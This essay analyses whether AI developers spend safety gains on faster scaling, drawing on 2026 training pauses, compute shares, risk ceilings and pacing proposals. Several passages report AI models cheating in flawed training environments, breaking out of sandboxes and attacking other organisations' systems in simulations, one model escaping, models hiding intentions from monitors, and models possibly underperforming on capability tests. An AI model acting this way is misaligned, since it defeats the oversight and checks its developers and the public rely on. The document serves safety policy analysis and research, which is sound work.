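In mid-August, Anthropic used a claim about safety as a reason to keep training, saying that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to stop. The contrast was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed two weeks later.

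Anthropic used the pause to build a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most reinforcement learning then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others stayed off pending a better classifier. The classifier would not have prevented the incidents that led to the pause. Those happened during hacking tests run by outside organisations, and Anthropic addressed them with new rules for its testing partners.

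Anthropic suspects that models become reckless partly because flawed training environments reward cheating, so fixing those environments may help address an underlying cause. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where a model could cheat or already had. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. None of Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved as badly.

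The company had already slowed down over this problem before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Afterwards, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed real problems that the automated monitors had flagged.

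The November delay is different because nothing had gone wrong. Dario Amodei said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before training its next generation of models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

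Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### When does a restart spend a safety gain?

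Resuming a delayed run is not necessarily risk compensation. A developer that adds safeguards and then does the same run a few weeks late keeps the whole safety gain. It offsets the gain only if it also enlarges the run. OpenAI has not published the size of its largest run before and after the pause, so the public record does not show which case is closer to what happened.

Compensation is more likely to appear in the length of a pause. Suppose people would need six weeks to find and fix the flaws in a training system, and agents can do the same work in two. A developer with a fixed standard for restarting will restart four weeks sooner at the same level of risk, using all of the agents' help to save time. If it kept the agents searching for the full six weeks, it would restart with fewer flaws. OpenAI's September pause was short and relied on agents, which fits the pattern of using their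 help to save time. But OpenAI also used part of the gain for protection by cutting off internet access and not resuming the model that had escaped.

The pauses are better evidence that developers slow down after bad news about safety, since both companies did so after learning that their systems were less safe than they had believed. This makes it more plausible that good news about safety speeds them up, but the two responses need not be equally strong. A break-in at another company brings public pressure and legal trouble, while few people outside a developer notice when an alignment method works better than expected.

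### How much compute goes to safety?

Crowding out might show up in how a developer divides its compute. In the best-known commitment, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received that much compute. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been struggling for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

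Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of compute could have become small. The promise covered only a fifth of the compute the company had in 2023, so if its total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a separate figure of about 20 percent, an estimate of how much compute its new monitoring takes relative to running the monitored models. The company does not count this as research, and the figure excludes compute spent on models it doesn't monitor. Still, the extra compute is a sign that OpenAI gave up some speed for protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic's comparable figure is from July 2026, when about 6 percent of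 its research compute went to safety during one week.

A single figure can't show whether safety's share of research compute is rising or falling, and a falling share wouldn't prove that a company had cut its safety work. Suppose a developer increases its safety compute from 6 units to 9 while its total research compute doubles from 100 to 200. Safety's share falls from 6 percent to 4.5 percent, even though safety researchers have 50 percent more compute.

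Staff moves are easier to interpret. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In November the company was moving staff again. Dozens of capability engineers had already transferred to safety work, and more than 100 further transfers were under way. These moves are evidence against crowding out, at least for now. But the spring criteria also meant that safety progress directly allowed ordinary development to resume, since a team that finished its security work sooner could return to building products sooner.

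### Would faster scaling show up in the trend?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a capability index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, which looks like a steady pace. If safety gains were making developers scale much faster, one might expect the pace to be rising, but this is weak evidence either way.

The trend is too coarse to detect changes of a few weeks. At 15 points a year, the index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks and 1.7 in six. Even if OpenAI's two-week pause had stopped all progress at the frontier, it would have lowered the index by less than the difference between two reasonable estimates of one year's growth. Compensation would also be hard to detect. A developer that brought a large run forward by six weeks because it felt safer would move the index by less than 2 points. The actual effects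 of a pause are probably smaller still, because other work continues. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, other research and its products during the summer pause.

A steady rate of progress can also hide two changes that cancel out. Progress might have slowed as improvements became harder to find if developers had not used safety gains to scale sooner. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If AI help roughly doubled the pace at one leading developer while the overall trend barely changed, progress without that help would presumably have slowed. This is only a guess, because other developers may have had less help.

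A sudden rise in the index would not settle the question either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. If he is right, AI help with capability research could explain the pace even if no developer felt any safer. The index also doesn't cover how much autonomy developers give their models, so it would miss cases where they responded to safety gains by giving models more of it.

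### Other reasons to train quickly

Competition alone could explain the pace of training. A developer that expects rivals to catch up has a reason to train as fast as it can, whatever its safety researchers discover. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. Competition could also explain why OpenAI kept its wider pause so short. Anthropic may add to the pressure. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing in order to set a good example, the company pushes others to race too.

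Money also affects how fast developers train, for similar reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they paused training in the summer, and Anthropic's sale in November raised $81.3 billion. In its listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company with that much new money can afford larger training runs even if it has learned nothing new about safety. Investors may also reward visible caution, in which case a pause would cost a company less than it appears to.

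Chips and electricity limit how fast developers can train, whatever progress they make on safety. If the hardware for OpenAI's largest run would not have been ready until late August anyway, holding back the run would have delayed the company very little, and hardware deliveries would explain the 28 August restart better than safeguards would. OpenAI's statement that the new requirements delayed frontier research makes this less likely, but only its internal schedule could rule it out.

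### How to measure compensation in AI

A study would have to establish what a developer planned before it learned about a safety gain, what it did afterwards, and what else changed in between. Companies already have much of this information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track how they divide their compute, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. It suggests sharing sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials. It also notes that when AI takes over routine tasks, researchers could use the saved time to oversee AI more closely or to make it more capable.

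These measurements would show where the time and compute went, but not why. To find out why, a developer could file its training plans with an outside evaluator in advance, listing each run's start date, its size, and anything that had to happen before it could begin. Each explanation for a change in the plan would then lead to a different prediction.

| Explanation | When a run would start earlier or grow | Records needed |
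|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | After planners learn of a safety gain, and mainly if the run was waiting for one | Dated safety results, approval criteria, planners' risk estimates |
| Capability spillover | After the technique comes into use, whatever planners believe about risk | Capability tests with and without the technique |
| Competition | After a rival's release or announcement | Internal forecasts of rivals' progress |
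| Revenue | After new funding or a jump in sales | Budgets and their approval dates |
| Chips and power | After new hardware starts working | Orders, deliveries and dates of connection |

Crowding out would not appear as an earlier run, so the evaluator would also need records of safety staff and compute.

Training runs that were not waiting for safety work can serve as a comparison group. Suppose that after a safety result, the runs waiting for it start three weeks ahead of plan, while other runs start one week ahead because some chips arrived early. The safety result then accounts for about two weeks of the speedup. To convert those two weeks into an offset share, evaluators would still have to estimate the risk of both the original plan and the new one, preferably without knowing which was which.

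Randomizing when the people who schedule training learn of safety gains would make the evidence stronger. The company would start using each new technique as soon as it worked, but would randomly choose whether to tell the schedulers about the safety gain immediately or four weeks later. Spillover would begin as soon as the technique was in use, but compensation could begin only when the schedulers knew about the gain. They would always have to hear bad news immediately. Keeping good news secret might be difficult in a company where the same people work on safety and schedule training.

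The main obstacle is the small number of runs. Suppose start dates vary around their targets with a standard deviation of about six weeks, and good news about safety brings them forward by two weeks. The study would need about 140 runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift at the usual significance level. No developer does that many frontier training runs. A study could reach that number only by including smaller decisions that developers make far more often, such as when to restart a paused environment or let an agent work without approval. But developers may respond to safety gains differently when deciding on their largest runs.

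## Which rules turn a safety gain into speed, and which keep it as lower risk?

A developer whose pause ends once its safeguards are good enough can use faster safety work to restart sooner. If the pause ends on a fixed date instead, faster safety work gives the developer better safeguards by that date.

Ending the pause when the safeguards are ready works like a risk ceiling. A risk ceiling caps the hazard (the chance of a catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet) and lets the speed of development vary. Ending the pause on a fixed date is an allocation rule. This kind of rule sets when development may proceed, or how a developer divides its compute, and lets the risk vary.

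### The same gain under a ceiling and an allocation rule

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares the two for the same 18-month takeoff period, with its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Developers at full speed would exceed it after about 13 months, so from then on they slow down just enough to stay at the ceiling and move the freed compute into safety research.

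The allocation rule sets "compute floors", or minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Safety research gets 25 percent from the start, and capability research gets 7.7 percent instead of its usual 50.

Gan sets both rules to delay development by 12 months in the main scenario, where a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The table shows the results if safety research is less productive.

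| Productivity of safety research | Delay with the ceiling | Total risk with the ceiling | Delay with compute floors | Total risk with compute floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main scenario's | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| Same as the main scenario | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |

With compute floors, raising productivity from half to its full value cuts the risk from 40 to 16 percent without changing any dates. The same increase brings development forward by 13 months with the ceiling.

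With the ceiling, total risk also falls, because developers spend fewer months close to the limit. But a monthly cap does not determine total risk. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months, so developers could obey the ceiling every month and still face more total risk than they would at full speed, as happens in the first two rows of the table.

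Those two rows depend on how Gan sets up the comparison. The table holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every row, so the models in the rows with weak safety research are less dangerous to begin with. If the models are instead equally dangerous in every row, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88 percent, with a delay of 33 months instead of 25.

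Gan fits the productivity of safety research to another of AI Futures Project's judgments, so that value, like the 18 months and the 75 percent, is not estimated from data. The contrast between the rules is more reliable than the numbers, because in the model the speed of capability research under compute floors does not depend on safety research.

### Obeying a ceiling and still spending the gain

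The ceiling looks worse in the table partly because developers do little extra safety work until they reach it. They could obey the same ceiling much more safely, for example by doing only safety research for a year, then following their original path while putting all their spare compute into safety. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, this plan leaves a 2 percent risk. But customers get no service until month 30, and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

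This plan meets the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario, and at exactly 69 percent the risk is 8 percent. If productivity rose to 100 percent and developers kept to the plan, the risk would fall to 2 percent. But a second plan would then also meet the ceiling, with a risk of 8 percent. It has 7.5 months of safety research at the start instead of 12, and a loss to customers of 4 percent instead of 13. Developers that switch to it still follow the rule, but they have used the whole safety gain for speed and service, an offset share of about 100 percent.

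A limit on total risk would address part of this problem, because developers would not get a new risk allowance every month. They could still use any safety gain that took them below the limit to scale faster.

A ceiling can also be impossible to keep. Without any protection, the most capable model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Even if all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, but a government that allows only a year's delay has 30 months. In that case, no rule could keep both the ceiling and the deadline, so a ceiling is most likely to fail when safety research is least productive.

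*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a rule that takes the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research alone. Every capability then arrives on its original date, so the whole benefit is lower risk. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, and developers do most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent.

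Gan calculates, however, that taking compute from capability research is cheaper than taking it from customers if that research uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works roughly like a ceiling, although it sets no monthly number. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes it as a list of safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. If AI agents help complete a missing safeguard, Anthropic can go ahead sooner.

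Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Dropping the pledge probably raises risk, but it also makes safety gains less likely to speed up training. Suppose Anthropic needs two more months to finish a safeguard, and AI agents cut this to one. Under the old pledge, the company would wait for the safeguard, so the agents would let it start training a month sooner. Under the new policy, with a rival close behind, it might start training immediately with or without the agents. The agents would then shorten the time the model goes without the safeguard, and the offset share would be close to zero, even though the public would have been safer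 under the pledge.

Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026, after it had dropped the pledge, so the policy is not the only thing that restrains the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to capability. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have therefore left themselves room to relax their rules in response to a competitor, when following those rules would put them at the greatest disadvantage.

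In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs as well as finished products. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the acceptable level of risk stays the same, such a rule only limits risk to that level, and each advance in alignment lets a developer justify a more ambitious run. To keep some of the gain as lower risk, whoever approves the safety cases would have to raise the standard as safety methods improve.

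Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is neither a ceiling nor an allocation rule. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's racing model each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits may still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but a company that becomes safer can use the gain as it likes.

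Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes laws requiring frontier developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of them. These duties would make a risk ceiling easier to enforce, because outsiders need this kind of information to tell whether a company has reached it, but they would not directly limit risk or speed.

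### Proposals for pacing development

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules the US government could impose. The table compares them with the pacing Amodei has called for.

| Proposal | What happens if safety research improves | What someone has to observe | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | The pause lasts just as long, unless the government ends it early | That no compute trains or improves models | Prepare training data in advance |
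| Compute floors, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Dates stay about the same and risk falls | What each block of compute does | Label capability research as safety research |
| A nine-month lag on the models used for AI research | Dates stay about the same and risk falls | Which models help with AI research | Disguise AI research as another kind of work |
| A risk ceiling, such as 1% a month per company | Developers may go faster | The risk itself | Persuade assessors that the risk is low |
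| Amodei's pacing | Developers may go faster, within any agreed limits | Whether companies follow their stated safety practices | Keep those practices vague |

The compute floors depend on telling safety research from capability research, and much research is both. AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of the work that counts towards the floor. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But publication could make the safety work less useful, because companies would avoid testing their newest models and methods in public. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, allowing approved exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the floor once the arrangement works.

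The minimum for customers also has loopholes. An outside firm could pay to use a model, have it generate training data, and send the data back to the developer. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' use of their models. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that it complies.

Regulators could also accidentally make compute floors act almost like ceilings. AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the floors as they measure how capable models are becoming. If they also lowered the floors after every promising safety result, the gains would go to speed. Tying the floors to measured capability would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training the models further on the tested tasks and seeing whether their scores jump.

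If the nine-month lag applied to all AI research, the agents working on alignment would also be nine months out of date. Exempting safety research would avoid this, but developers could then pass off capability research as safety work. One option AI Futures Project considers is to allow safety research only within the published allocation, where other people can see it.

AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best of the four if regulators can make it work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and regulators would combine the estimates. A company could meet the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. If it needed to do neither, it would not have to slow down. The proposal deliberately lets developers go faster when they have strong evidence of safety, because more capable models can help with safety research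 and bring other benefits.

The proposed limit is also very high compared with aviation's. American regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to be at most 1 in a billion per flight hour, while the proposed limit would allow each company a 1 in 100 chance per month of something far worse. Three companies each using their full allowance would reach a combined risk of about 42 percent in 18 months.

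False confidence does more damage under a ceiling than under an allocation rule. Suppose the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues warned of led assessors to estimate each company's risk at 1 percent a month when it was really 2 percent. The total risk after 18 months would be about 66 percent instead of 42, and the companies would have sped up because of a gain that did not exist. The same mistake would not change any dates under compute floors unless regulators changed the floors. Under a ceiling, companies would also press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a simple compute rule.

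Amodei wants pacing to give risk prevention "time to keep up", so if risk prevention speeds up, capabilities can speed up too. But he also argues that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Once AI agents make safety research faster, these two aims can lead to different choices. A developer could spend the full year on alignment and end up much safer, or reach the old level of safety in a few months and move on.

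Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have permanent, employee-like access to each company and check whether it follows its stated practices, including during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Whether a company could use a safety gain to scale faster would depend on the limits the companies agree on, since the evaluators alone would not stop it. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons.

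Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A rule requiring this would make developers respond to warning signs, but they would also need a rule for what to do when safety improves. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would stop developers from using a safety gain to release models more widely, but they could still use it to train new ones.

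### The case for spending gains on speed

The benefits of AI arrive sooner if developers go faster. Amodei makes this point at the start of his first essay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A year's delay may mean that some people who are ill now die before a cure arrives.

How much risk is worth taking for an earlier start depends on how far ahead one looks. As a made-up example, suppose AI brings the same benefit every year, a catastrophe would end all of it, and the chance of a catastrophe is 25 percent. Someone who counts the next 50 years should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who counts only the next 5 years should accept it only if it lowers the risk by at least about 19 points. Unlike future generations, a patient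 with a fatal illness and a company that needs to repay investors have reasons to take the shorter view.

The example also leaves out the harm of the catastrophe itself. Counting that harm would make delay more attractive. Few people would want a developer to settle this question for everyone. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and would leave the decision to democratic processes.

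Competition is another argument for speed, because if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one may take its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Neither government has been encouraging. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump responded to Amodei's call by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

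AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to slow down. It estimates the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. This is because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a faster developer might only give China a better model to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead.

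This reply works better for an allocation rule than for a ceiling. Compute floors can set a one-year limit on the delay in advance, whereas the ceiling in Gan's scenario might cause a delay of one year or four, depending on how productive safety research is. A government worried about a rival would have good reason to abandon the ceiling halfway.

Developers may also want to stay in front so that they can set a good example, though Mowshowitz objects that a company can do that from second place. The argument for staying in front would be weaker still if rivals agreed to slow down and could check on each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for verifying that competitors have slowed down, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

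### Does going slower prolong the danger?

A slower path can also be more dangerous in itself. Gan separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which depends on how much capability rises. If developers take longer to cover the same range of capability, they add to the risk from use without reducing the risk from training. The delay lowers risk only if safety researchers use the time well.

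If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors in Gan's scenario raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. A lag on the models used for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because the lag adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

This is a serious objection to slowing down for its own sake, but it holds only if safety research is almost useless. If that research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the compute floors still lower the risk by 15 points. Nobody has measured its productivity, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' study improved every fault they worked on, so zero is hard to believe.

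Some slower paths avoid the problem even if safety research fails. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points without any safety progress. The early models are not very dangerous, and developers' supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, so developers later move through the most dangerous stage faster. The result assumes that training a stronger model quickly is no more dangerous than training it slowly. If rushing makes each step riskier, the pause could backfire. Even without that added risk, a pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

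Gan also assumes that the current model stays in use while developers wait. Developers could instead restrict its access to tools, keep it away from sensitive systems or withdraw it. They would lose customers, but they would reduce the exposure that makes waiting dangerous.
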